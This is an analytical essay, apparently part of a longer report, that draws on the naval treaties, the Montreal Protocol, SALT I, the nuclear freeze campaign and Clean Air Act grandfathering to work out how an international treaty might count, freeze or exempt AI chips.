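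In 1921 admirals still judged a navy's strength by its battleships, and carriers were so new that the treaty classed all existing ones as experimental. Twenty years later, Akagi and Kaga were two of the six carriers from which Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan lost both at Midway in June 1942, a month after the United States lost Lexington in the Coral Sea. Saratoga survived the war.

*The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) recounts the political scientist Hedley Bull's argument that limits on battleships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. Salmond, a delegate, had already written in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922), his official report to the New Zealand government, that the treaty restricted battleships but not aircraft, which might become the battleship's most formidable enemy.

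Navies would probably have built large carriers anyway, since aircraft were improving quickly and several countries already had smaller carriers. The conversion clause gave the United States and Japan two big, fast carriers each, sooner and more cheaply than if they had built them from scratch. Some of the capacity that the treaty removed from the battle fleets therefore went into carriers, which would later replace battleships.

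### Factories in the Montreal Protocol's baseline

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, dealt with unfinished factories more precisely. Its production limits used each country's 1986 production as a baseline. Article 2(6) allowed a country to add to that baseline the output of a factory that did not yet exist in 1986.

The negotiators wrote this mainly for the Soviet Union, which had planned new factories in its five-year plan for 1986 to 1990. The wording is general, but the conditions, set out in *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, are strict:

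- The country could not be one of the developing countries to which Article 5 gave separate, easier terms.
- The factory had to be under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day the protocol opened for signature.
- National legislation had to have provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- The country had to complete it by 31 December 1990.
- The extra production could not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

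The country also had to notify the protocol's secretariat by the time it added the production.

The legislation date stopped governments from raising their baselines by approving factories in the last months of the talks, and the deadline stopped them from claiming credit for factories they might never finish. The limit per person allowed a country of 280 million people, roughly the population of the Soviet Union, 140,000 tonnes a year. But the limit applied to consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports, so it did not directly restrict what a new factory could make for export.

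A chip treaty could use most of these conditions. It might count an order only if the buyer had signed a binding contract by the cutoff and the data centre had received its permits some months earlier. The chips would have to arrive within, say, a year. The limit per person would be harder to agree on, because AI computing is far more concentrated in a few countries than refrigerators and spray cans were. If the limit were 0.03 H100e per person and Country A had 400 million people, A could hold 12 million H100e and add only half of its order. A smaller rich country that rents out computing abroad might not be able to add any chips.

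A treaty condition based on domestic permits could also treat two identical projects differently because of local law. When an American town or county stops issuing permits for new data centres, a developer who has a valid permit and has spent substantial money in reliance on it can usually finish under the old rules. Lawyers call this a vested right. Most states require some actual building or spending, but a few protect a developer who has only filed a complete application. A vested right to finish a building also does little to settle how many chips the owner may put in it. Companies often build data centres in phases, and one building can hold several generations of chips in turn.

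### From wafer to rack

A chip's eventual owner may not be known until late in production, whereas a navy normally owned its ship from the day the yard laid the keel. A foundry makes chips on silicon wafers for a designer such as Nvidia. Other firms may then package the chips with memory and build them into servers, and the seller can often switch a chip to a different buyer until it ships. If Country A counts the chips it has ordered and the foundry's country counts the wafers in the foundry, both could claim the same computing power.

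Each stage needs its own rule:

- **Wafers.** Inspectors can count them in the factory, but some chips on each wafer won't work, and the finished ones may have no assigned buyer. A treaty could leave them out of every country's baseline, or credit them only to a buyer with a contract for that production.
- **Packaged chips.** These can carry serial numbers, and a buyer could have them running within weeks or months. They are the closest equivalent to Mutsu as Hughes described it, launched but not in service.
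- **Paid orders.** A deposit shows that the buyer was serious, but companies that fear a shortage may order the same chips from two suppliers and cancel one order later. A rich buyer can also pay early to look more committed.
- **Delivered crates.** These are finished chips in their owner's hands, so they should count in full. At the end of 2025, on the assumptions used earlier, between 4 and 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running. A treaty that counted only working chips would leave all of these out.
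- **Unfinished data centres.** An empty building has no computing power. If the treaty counts the chips ordered for it, counting the building as well would give the owner credit twice.

Parts complicate a limit because their owners can stockpile them. Hughes's proposal would have prohibited countries from making hull sections, engines or guns for a replacement ship before their governments had authorised the ship, but the final treaty left this rule out. Chipmakers could likewise stockpile unpackaged chips and high-bandwidth memory, then assemble them quickly after the count.

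Relations between two countries may break down while one is making chips for the other. Article XVII of the Washington treaty barred a country at war from taking over a warship that it was building for another power, or one that it had finished but not delivered. A chip treaty might need the same rule for undelivered chips, since few countries can make advanced AI chips and the rest depend on those few.

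### Half of A's orders and a fifth of B's

Suppose the treaty freezes each country at its holdings on the cutoff date, and the parties agree to count unfinished chips by how far along they are. In the table, chips and credit are in millions of H100e. The weights and the quantities at each stage are invented.

| Stage on the cutoff date | Weight | A's chips | A's credit | B's chips | B's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
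| Delivered in crates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Packaged, not delivered | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Wafers in production | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ordered, production not begun | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

A's orders are half complete on average and B's are one-fifth complete. If orders count in proportion to how complete they are, A's limit is 12 million (10 million already owned plus 2 million for orders) and B's is 1.2 million (1 million plus 0.2 million). If all orders counted in full, the limits would be 14 million and 2 million.

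B would much prefer the second rule, full counting, because it would double B's limit and raise A's by 40%. The ratio of A's limit to B's would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. Counting by completion would leave it at 10:1, the same as if no orders counted. A might still support full counting, because its limit would be 2 million higher than under counting by completion, and its lead over B would be 12 million instead of 10.8 million.

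The weighted rule also does not settle what happens to the part of each order that gets no credit. If A and B take delivery of everything, A has 14 million H100e against a limit of 12 million and has to retire 2 million H100e of older chips. B has 2 million against a limit of 1.2 million and has to retire 0.8 million, most of what it owned before. Both could cancel part of their orders instead. At $30,000 per H100e, the uncredited part of A's order is worth $60 billion. The American government had paid for its unfinished warships, so it bore the loss on those it scrapped. Companies would own most of the unfinished chips, and someone would have to decide whether to compensate them.

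Orders with the same average completion can differ greatly. A's orders would also be half complete if 2 million H100e had arrived in crates and the factories had not started on the other 2 million. That would be worth more to A in a race, since the delivered chips could be running within weeks. It would also be easier to verify, because inspectors could count finished chips and ignore the rest.

Weights also create a new reason to rush. If A persuades its suppliers to work on its chips first and raises its average weight from a half to three quarters by the cutoff date, its limit rises by 1 million, as much as B's entire stock. If factories are already full, B's chips will be delayed. Governments could prevent this by basing the weights on production records from the day they announced the talks, but companies may not want to show foreign inspectors what stage each customer's order had reached.

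A simpler rule would count only delivered chips. A would get 11 million and B would get 1 million. The rule is easy to check, but A would still gain by speeding up deliveries, and a shipment that arrived a day late would get no credit. By contrast, the 1972 freeze on missile launchers included launchers on Soviet submarines still under construction.

The best compromise is probably to count packaged chips as well as delivered ones, if they have serial numbers and a named buyer. This would exclude wafers and unstarted orders, which are the hardest to assign. In this example, A would have 12 million chips and B still only 1 million, so B would have good reason to ask for something in exchange, such as permission to finish its order and retire old chips later.

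### Converting surplus chips

A country over its limit might ask to keep surplus chips for permitted work instead of destroying them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations but let people keep using existing AI models. A chip taken out of training could run one of those models for a hospital or school. Many chips used for training can also run models, so the conversion might need no new hardware.

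The conversion would also be easy to reverse. A data centre can switch from running a model to training one by loading different software, whereas turning a battlecruiser into a carrier took years in a shipyard and nobody could undo it in secret. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the draft's training limit, so 10,000 converted chips could reach it in about 28 hours if they worked together efficiently. A monthly inspection might miss that. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors ongoing physical access at first, while engineers developed tamper-resistant ways to check what the chips were doing.

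Article XIII of the Washington treaty prohibited countries from turning a scrapped ship back into a warship, except for the carriers. To make this harder, the scrapping rules required countries to remove equipment including the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio sets. Countries had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make the first group of ships unfit for war, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. Each country could keep one ship as a target for gunnery practice, but only after removing most of the same equipment.

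Equipment removed to meet a limit can sometimes be put back. Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Japan turned the battleship Hiei into a training ship by taking out some of its guns, armour and boilers. After the naval treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, Japan rebuilt it as a battleship, and it escorted the carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

Taking out the fast connections that let thousands of chips train one large model together might be the equivalent of removing the guns. The chips could still run smaller models and do some scientific work. But the owner could reinstall the cables and switches, or buy more if the originals had been given up. A permanent change to the chip itself would be safer, though it might be expensive to make on millions of chips already in service, and inspectors would need a way to confirm it.

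A conversion rule also has to specify whether converted chips still count toward a limit. Ships converted to carriers did count, but toward a separate limit. If converted chips didn't count toward any limit, Country A could move 4 million H100e to permitted work, fill its whole allowance with new chips, and still have the old ones available if the treaty collapsed.

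## Freezing holdings at current levels

A freeze is attractive because nobody has to negotiate a ratio. It avoids the kind of argument Hughes had with Japan over unfinished ships in 1921, and it can start as soon as the parties sign. But it keeps whatever ratio exists when it starts, so Country B would be accepting a tenth of Country A's computing capacity for as long as the freeze lasted.

The United States and the Soviet Union froze most of their long-range missile launchers in 1972, and in the early 1980s a large American movement wanted them to freeze nuclear weapons altogether. Opponents of both ideas objected to the ratio of American to Soviet weapons that a freeze would preserve. The 1972 freeze also let both countries improve the weapons they kept, and allowing such improvements would be a bigger problem in a freeze on chips.

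### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It was to last five years while the two countries negotiated a fuller treaty. The agreement, reproduced in NTI's *SALT I*, limited launchers (the silos and submarine tubes that fire missiles) but not warheads. Each country used its own satellites and other intelligence, rather than inspectors, to check the other's compliance.

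Neither country could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. They agreed to follow the rule from the day they signed, so neither could use the five weeks in between to start more silos. They could finish silos already under active construction but could not resume work they had suspended.

The State Department (1972) told Nixon that the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers and was building none. It estimated the Soviet total, including silos under construction, at about 1,618. The agreement gives no ICBM figures for either country.

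The rules for submarines were more flexible. Each country had a base level of launchers and a higher ceiling. To go above the base level, it had to retire an old launcher for each new one.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs, 26 May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles, base level | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Submarine missiles, ceiling | 710 | 950 |

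The exchange was one for one, so it did not change either country's total, and the ratio stayed at about 1.4 to 1 in the Soviet Union's favour. But it made obsolete launchers more valuable. The Soviet Union had 209 launchers for SS-7s and SS-8s, land-based missiles first deployed before 1964, and it could trade each one for a launcher on a modern submarine. It did not have to begin dismantling the old launchers until the replacement submarine started sea trials.

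### Forty-eight submarines or forty-three

Even a freeze needs a starting count. The Soviet negotiators said their country had 48 modern missile submarines in service or under construction, while the CIA estimated 41 to 43. On 21 May Kissinger (1972), Nixon's national security adviser, told the American delegation in *Backchannel Message From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that he could not accept 48. He thought Congress would insist that the Soviet Union retire some old submarines as it built up to the ceiling of 62.

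Some of the difference may have come from which submarines counted as under construction. The Americans wanted to include those on building ways, in launch basins, being fitted out or on sea trials, but the Soviets had not accepted that definition.

The two sides switched from counting submarines to counting launchers, and the Americans proposed a Soviet base level of 740. Gerard Smith (1972) explained the number to Kissinger in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*. American intelligence estimated that modern Soviet submarines had 608 to 652 launchers. Adding about 100 on older boats gave a range of 708 to 752, and Smith called 740, near the top of that range, "a relatively safe arbitrary figure." The agreed future ceiling of 950, minus the 209 old ICBM launchers, is 741, so the base level for existing launchers was partly derived from that ceiling.

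On 25 May, the day before the signing, American and Soviet negotiators were still arguing about which old submarines counted toward the base level of 740 launchers. Counting them all would use up part of that level, and the Soviet Union would have to start retiring launchers sooner. Deputy Chairman Leonid Smirnov agreed to count the old nuclear-powered boats but not the diesel ones, which carried about 70 missiles. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger told him, "The arithmetic is not hard, the politics is hard." The Senate would not accept an agreement that let the Soviet Union keep building without giving anything up.

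When the meeting resumed that night, Kissinger offered not to count the diesel submarines unless the Soviet Union put modern missiles on them. The final protocol contains that rule.

The 70 disputed missiles were about 3% of the Soviet total, and both sides considered them obsolete. Under the compromise, the old nuclear-powered boats used up roughly 30 of the 740 launchers, which left 710 for modern submarines. By the American estimate, that was 58 to 102 more than the Soviet Union had in service or under construction, so it could add about four to six submarines, with 16 missiles each, before it had to retire anything.

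### More warheads on the same launchers

The Interim Agreement allowed both countries to modernise and replace their missiles. The United States was already fitting some of its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. The State Department assured Nixon that the agreement did not prohibit converting launchers for the land-based Minuteman III and the submarine-launched Poseidon, both of which carried MIRVs.

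According to *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (May 1972), attributed to Kissinger's office, the programme would raise the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100, and converting the rest of the Minuteman force could add nearly 1,000 more. The number of American warheads on these missiles could therefore almost triple without any new silos.

Each side had offered to limit MIRVs on terms that the other rejected. The Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment, which they thought would be easiest to verify. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but would not accept the on-site inspections that the Americans considered necessary to verify this. A testing ban would also have made it hard for the Soviet Union to catch up with the United States, which had already tested its own MIRVs.

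The freeze suited the Americans because they were improving missiles and had no plans to build more launchers before the late 1970s. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. Kissinger's office estimated that at that rate it could have had 80 to 85 modern ones in five years, well above the ceiling of 62. This estimate is the best evidence that the freeze restrained anything. Kissinger's office conceded in its notes that the Soviet Union might not have intended to exceed its existing number of land-based missiles anyway.

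The Soviet Union could modernise too. *The Aftermath of SALT*, a magazine article, warned that the Soviets could replace their 313 heavy SS-9s with a missile that carried nearly twice the payload. The two sides had agreed that silo dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15%, but a 15% increase in both depth and diameter would raise a silo's volume by about 52%. The agreement also banned converting light launchers into heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on what counted as a heavy missile. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its light SS-11s with the SS-19, a much larger missile with up to six warheads.

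### The Jackson amendment

Critics said that the Soviet Union could catch up on MIRVs but that the United States could not catch up on launchers while the freeze lasted. The leading critic, Democratic senator Henry Jackson, said "You cannot freeze technology," according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972).

Jackson proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement, but did not try to defeat the agreement itself. His amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*, 1972), and the House accepted the amended resolution by 308 to 4 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 594*, 1972).

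Jackson's definition of equality changed over time. Speeches collected in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009) show that in early August he wanted equal numbers of land-based and submarine missiles. Later that month he also wanted to consider throw-weight, the weight a missile can carry. By September he was including long-range bombers.

Bombers were a large part of the administration's answer. The United States had about 450 B-52s, and the Soviet Union had about 190 heavy bombers. Adding these to the launchers gives about 2,160 for the United States and 2,550 for the Soviet Union, which lowers the ratio of Soviet to American forces from 1.4 to about 1.2. The United States also had more warheads, and its aircraft in Europe could reach Soviet territory. In the Senate, Hubert Humphrey argued that even the less favourable projection showed the two arsenals almost in balance over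 the five years (Congressional Record (1972), 3 August).

The Soviet Union used some of the same facts to argue that it deserved a larger number. Its negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that American bases near Soviet territory and the submarines of America's allies justified the Soviet lead. If those allies built more submarines than they already had in service or under construction, the Soviet Union would claim the right to build more too. The United States rejected this twice. A chip freeze could face the same objection if one party could rent large data centres from its allies.

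The administration was right that launcher numbers alone were a poor measure of the balance in 1972. Jackson had the better argument about the longer term, because the Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs within a few years.

The freeze let the two governments put off the question of a ratio for about two and a half years. In November 1974 they agreed on equal ceilings, which they wrote into the SALT II treaty of 1979, though the United States never ratified it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives the ceilings as 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each country, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Compared with the 1972 figures, the Soviet Union would have had to cut about 150 and the United States could have added about 240.

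### The nuclear freeze campaign

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American disarmament researcher, published a short "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". In it she asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed to deliver them. SALT I had let both countries put better missiles in old silos, which the freeze would also have stopped. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg presented the freeze as a way to keep the existing parity and open the way to deep cuts.

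On 5 August 1982 the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a nuclear freeze resolution with one that supported President Ronald Reagan's approach, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would cut their forces first and then freeze them at equal, lower levels. On 4 May 1983, after months of debate and many amendments, the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 to 149. The Senate rejected a similar proposal that October.

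Reagan said in a televised speech in March 1983 that a freeze would reward the Soviet Union for its military build-up and stop the United States from modernising its ageing forces. He also called it largely unverifiable. His administration was especially worried about large Soviet land-based missiles and the SS-20, a medium-range missile that could hit Western Europe. NATO planned to deploy new American missiles from late 1983 to counter the SS-20s, and an immediate freeze would have blocked that deployment while leaving the SS-20s in place.

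The campaign replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall, though each side led in some weapons. *A perilous sense of security*, an article with figures up to 1982, supports this for strategic weapons. It says the Soviet Union had fielded the larger land-based missile force since 1969, but the United States had always had more strategic weapons in total. Nixon's officials had defended SALT I in much the same way, and Reagan's case resembled Jackson's. The campaign's reply was weaker on medium-range missiles in Europe, where NATO had nothing comparable to the SS-20.

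Supporters argued that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a numerical limit. To check a limit of 1,000 missiles, intelligence agencies have to be able to tell 1,000 missiles from 1,001, whereas any new missile violates a halt. This argument is convincing for flight tests and large missiles, which satellites and radar can detect, but less so for warheads and small cruise missiles, which factories make indoors.

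Neither argument transfers well to chips. Countries A and B have no rough parity to preserve, since their holdings differ tenfold. Because chips wear out much sooner than nuclear weapons, a freeze meant to hold the stock steady has to let factories make replacements. Inspectors who found a factory producing chips would then have to work out whether it was making too many.

### Counting chips or capacity

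A freeze on the number of chips would leave the same gap as the freeze on launchers. Suppose a country owns 10 million chips, each as fast as an H100, and the treaty lets it replace them one for one. If it replaces each chip with one three times as fast, its capacity triples to 30 million H100e. If the treaty freezes capacity instead, the country can replace its 10 million chips with only about 3.3 million of the faster ones.

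| Capacity in millions of H100e | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the freeze begins | 10 | 1 | 10:1 |
| Count freeze, both buy faster chips | 30 | 3 | 10:1 |
| Count freeze, only A can buy them | 30 | 1 | 30:1 |
| Capacity freeze, whoever buys them | 10 | 1 | 10:1 |

If both countries upgrade, the ratio stays the same but the gap grows from 9 million to 27 million. If export controls prevent B from buying the faster chips, A's lead triples. The United States gained a similar advantage by having MIRVs first. B could eventually catch up on speed, but it would still be allowed only a tenth as many chips as A.

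A count freeze also favours countries with many slow chips. If B's 1 million H100e were all A100s, it would own about 3.1 million chips, and replacing them all with B200s would give it 7.8 million H100e. A could reach 25 million by replacing its H100s with B200s, so its lead would shrink from 10:1 to about 3:1. Anyone who expected a count freeze would therefore do best to buy the cheapest chips that qualified, because each would carry the right to a much better replacement, as the Soviet Union's old SS-7 launchers did.

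If a treaty froze the number of chips, owners could add computing power only by replacing old chips with faster ones, so they would have a reason to scrap working chips early. A freeze on total computing power would weaken this incentive, though owners could still save electricity by upgrading.

A treaty could also limit how much faster a replacement chip may be, as SALT I did with the size of silos. The negotiators of SALT I measured the permitted increase from a silo's "present dimensions", so successive increases could not compound. If a chip treaty instead allowed each new generation to be 15% faster than the one before, capacity would double after five generations.

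Freezing capacity is the better choice, but it wouldn't stop all improvement, because H100e measures only one kind of performance. Nvidia designed the H20 with much less computing power than its best chips but better memory, which makes it ideal for running models, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*. About 6.7 H20s equal one H100e, and with 96 gigabytes each, they have about eight times the memory of one 80-gigabyte H100. A country could therefore stay within its capacity limit while becoming able to run AI models for many more people.

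Better software would also let countries do more with a frozen stock, so a freeze on chips alone would slow AI progress but not stop it. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with a given amount of computing to keep getting more capable as algorithms and data improve, which is why their draft treaty restricts some AI research as well as chips.

### The 2022 export controls as a one-sided freeze

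Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes the chip controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 as a "freeze-in-place" strategy. The United States set a threshold for the chips that American companies could sell to China and did not plan to raise it as Chinese chips improved.

This differed from SALT I in two ways. The controls restricted the kind of chip a Chinese company could buy, not how many it could own, and they left the United States free to expand and improve its own stock. Their purpose was to make the American lead as wide as possible. The United States also tightened the threshold later, so the Chinese side of the freeze didn't stay fixed either. By 2025 a B200 had about 17 times the computing capacity of an H20, using the conversion rates given earlier.

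China had not agreed to the controls and looked for ways around them. According to Rhodium Group, gaps in the controls gave it time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, and foreign suppliers continued to service its chipmaking equipment. Huawei used two little-known Chinese design firms to obtain parts for its AI chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. That made it hard to tell how many chips China could make without help. US government sources estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while other estimates that included the parts from TSMC were 700,000 or more.

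Rhodium Group says the controls greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, but in July 2025 it thought calling them a failure was premature. The results of the restrictions on chipmaking equipment were still uncertain, and DeepSeek had trained its successful model on Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could no longer legally buy.

That month the Trump administration promised to license the H20 again, three months after restricting it. Rhodium Group interprets this as a possible move to a "sliding scale", under which the United States would allow better chips into China as Chinese companies learned to make comparable ones. Officials hoped this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But China would have another reason to support its own chipmakers, because each improvement could lead the United States to relax its controls further.

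A treaty freeze on capacity would bind both countries, so it would not produce the same widening gap. The country with fewer chips would still have reason to improve whatever the treaty left out, such as memory, software or its ability to make chips once the freeze ended. SALT I expired after five years, and a chip freeze with an end date would give both countries time to prepare for the next round. China's objections to a fixed gap, covered later, would make even a temporary freeze difficult to negotiate.

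## Exempting old assets: power plants under the Clean Air Act

A freeze counts every chip a country owns. A treaty could instead exempt old chips and limit only new ones. The United States did this with coal-fired power plants in the Clean Air Act of 1970, and many of the exempt plants ran for decades longer than Congress had expected.

### Strict standards for new plants

Under the 1970 act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set emission standards for new sources of pollution. A large coal boiler whose construction began after 1971 could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. The states decided what to require of existing plants, and they generally required less.

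Congress widened the gap between the rules for old and new plants in 1977. Large new coal plants now had to remove up to 90% of the sulfur dioxide that their fuel would otherwise have released, which in practice meant installing a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust gas. The owners of these new plants also had to get a permit through a programme called New Source Review. An old plant had to meet the same federal standards as a new one if its owner modified it in a way that increased pollution (Nash and Revesz, *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, 2007). A federal appeals court said in 1979 that old plants' exemption was "not to constitute perpetual immunity".

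Congress expected the old plants to close anyway. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that lawmakers assumed a plant would last about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker thought most of the 200 coal plants already over 20 years old would be gone within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still in use in 2018.

The forecast failed partly because engineers got better at refurbishing old plants. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air*, by the early 1980s an owner could restore a plant's efficiency and keep running it regularly instead of putting it on standby. The law also gave owners a reason to keep old plants running, because exempt plants usually didn't need a scrubber. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, plus about $1 million to $2 million a year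 to run.

### How an exemption lengthens a plant's life

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, uses a simple model to explain the incentive to keep old machines. A machine costs more to maintain each year, and its owner retires it when its annual maintenance costs as much as it earns. New machines have to earn back their purchase price, so if a rule makes them more expensive, the price of what they produce has to rise. Old machines then earn more too, so their owners keep them longer.

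If there is no interest and maintenance costs rise by *c* dollars each year, the best retirement age in this model is √(2*M*/*c*), where *M* is the price of a new machine. Bialek and colleagues cite an EPA estimate that pollution controls made up 20 to 27% of a new plant's capital cost. At 25%, the controls raise the price of a plant by a third and the retirement age by about 15%, from 30 years to nearly 35. This calculation leaves out the cost of running the controls, which would delay retirement further.

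Scrubbers cost so much to run that utilities sometimes ran their old plants at full capacity and ran the new, cleaner ones less. Stavins therefore warns that a stricter standard for new plants can increase pollution for a while.

Duke Energy's plants show how much an owner might spend to keep an exempt plant in use. By the late 1980s, some of its exempt plants were so worn that they were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit, according to court documents cited by Bialek and colleagues. Inflation may account for part of that difference.

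### How much difference the exemption made

Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, studied about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, 87% of which were exempt from the federal standards in 1985. Old boilers differ from new ones in many ways besides their legal status, so he relied on boilers between 16 and 25 years old, some of which were exempt and some not. He used their owners' choices to estimate how much the standards cost, then simulated what would have happened if the exemption had ended in 1985.

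In the simulation, owners scrapped about 350 more boilers in the first year, and sulfur dioxide emissions were 60% lower by 1995. But in a version that treated the standards as a charge on total emissions, the reduction was only about 5%, because owners could comply by running old boilers less. Heutel prefers the first version because the actual standards limited emissions per unit of fuel. He also says exempt boilers used only 7% of the fuel, a figure that is hard to reconcile with a 60% cut and may be a misprint.

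When Heutel kept the exemption and made the standards for new boilers 10% stricter, owners scrapped fewer old boilers, as the theory predicts. Emissions still fell by 10%, because most of the replacements that owners didn't build would have burned coal. He therefore found that the exemption discouraged investment, but he didn't find that stricter standards increased pollution.

The most recent estimate comes from Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025), in *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the published version of the 2022 draft. They compared exempt boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review and controlled for state pollution rules. The exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, which implies a drop from about 4% to 1.6%. At those rates, 72% of exempt boilers would survive another 20 years, compared with 44% without the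 exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or about 48 days.

The cost to society is much less certain. The published article puts the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, while the draft put it at up to $65 billion. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, is also a prominent critic of the exemption, which he and Jack Lienke call a "tragic flaw" in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*.

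Other studies agree more about regulation's effect on the age of plants than about its effect on pollution. One study that Stavins reviews found that regulation raised the average age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but it mostly found no effect of age on emissions.

### Repairs, upgrades and lawsuits

New Source Review was supposed to stop owners from running exempt plants indefinitely. It did not apply to routine maintenance, but Congress never precisely defined the difference between maintenance and modification. The EPA settled most cases by negotiating with owners, according to the Cato Institute's *New Source Review*.

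For most of the 1980s, the EPA did little to enforce the rule. In 1988 it decided that a proposed overhaul of several Wisconsin Electric coal units was too extensive to be routine, and a court upheld this in 1990. On 3 November 1999, the Justice Department filed seven lawsuits against utilities, and the EPA issued an order against the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity*. The government said the companies had modified plants without permits over the previous 15 to 20 years. It wanted them to install modern pollution controls or close the plants, and asked for penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation.

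Utilities replied that the EPA had changed the rules. *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform* (Gattuso 2002) argues that from 1996 the agency adopted an extreme interpretation that covered minor projects, including some that made plants safer or more efficient. The EPA said it was applying the same rule as before.

Efficiency improvements were difficult to handle because a plant that burns less fuel per unit of electricity is cheaper to run, so its owner may run it more and emit more over the year. In 2000, Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a more fuel-efficient design. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, and the company agreed to keep the plant's output at its previous level to avoid the new-plant standards.

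Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, tested whether the threat of enforcement discouraged investment in old coal plants. They compared plants without scrubbers to plants that already had them, which had much less to lose by triggering the rule. The plants with scrubbers were newer and larger, so Bushnell and Wolfram controlled for age and size. In the published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012), they found that tougher enforcement reduced capital spending at plants without scrubbers but had no discernible effect on emissions or other inputs.

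In 2003 the Bush administration issued a rule that would have treated equipment replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's value in a year. An owner could have spent the plant's full value in five years without losing the exemption. The courts blocked the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006, according to the National Academies. Regulators went back to judging projects case by case. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Duke's rebuilds, that the EPA could compare a plant's annual emissions before and after a project, not just its hourly emissions. This mattered because a rebuilt plant can run for many more hours a year.

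The exemption for unmodified plants is still in force, and recent federal policy has favoured old coal plants. The National Wildlife Federation's *Rolling Back Clean Air Protections* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about 70 of them had received new exemptions from other parts of the Clean Air Act, and the House had passed bills to ease permitting. In January the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other methods (Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking*, 2026).

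### In defence of the exemption

Pollution controls are usually cheaper to design into a new plant than to fit to one built without space for them, and owners of old plants had invested under earlier law. The Center for Progressive Reform, which criticises how the exemption worked in practice, says Congress considered both when it exempted old plants.

Stavins accepts that these claims are reasonable but thinks the cost argument is short-sighted, because it ignores the incentive to keep old plants open. He also points out that companies building new plants may not find the arrangement fair. Existing companies benefit when their competitors face higher costs.

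Past investment is a good reason to give owners time to recover the cost of a plant, but it only weakly supports exempting the plant after a rebuild, because the owners chose to invest again knowing the new standards.

For chips, the cost argument applies to verification but hardly at all to the cap itself. Building security features into new chips may be cheaper than retrofitting old ones, but no retrofit can make an H100 count as less computing power, so its owner can only switch it off or give it up.

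### Modifying an exempt chip

A treaty that exempts individual chips also has to specify which changes end the exemption. The simplest rule would tie the exemption to the chip's serial number. An owner could replace a fan, a power supply or the server around the chip and keep the exemption, but a replacement chip would count as new even if it were the same model. This avoids much of the trouble with power plants, because an owner can rebuild a boiler one part at a time, whereas an AI chip is a single sealed package. Exempting whole servers would bring the problem back, because an owner could swap the old chips for much faster ones, one at a time.

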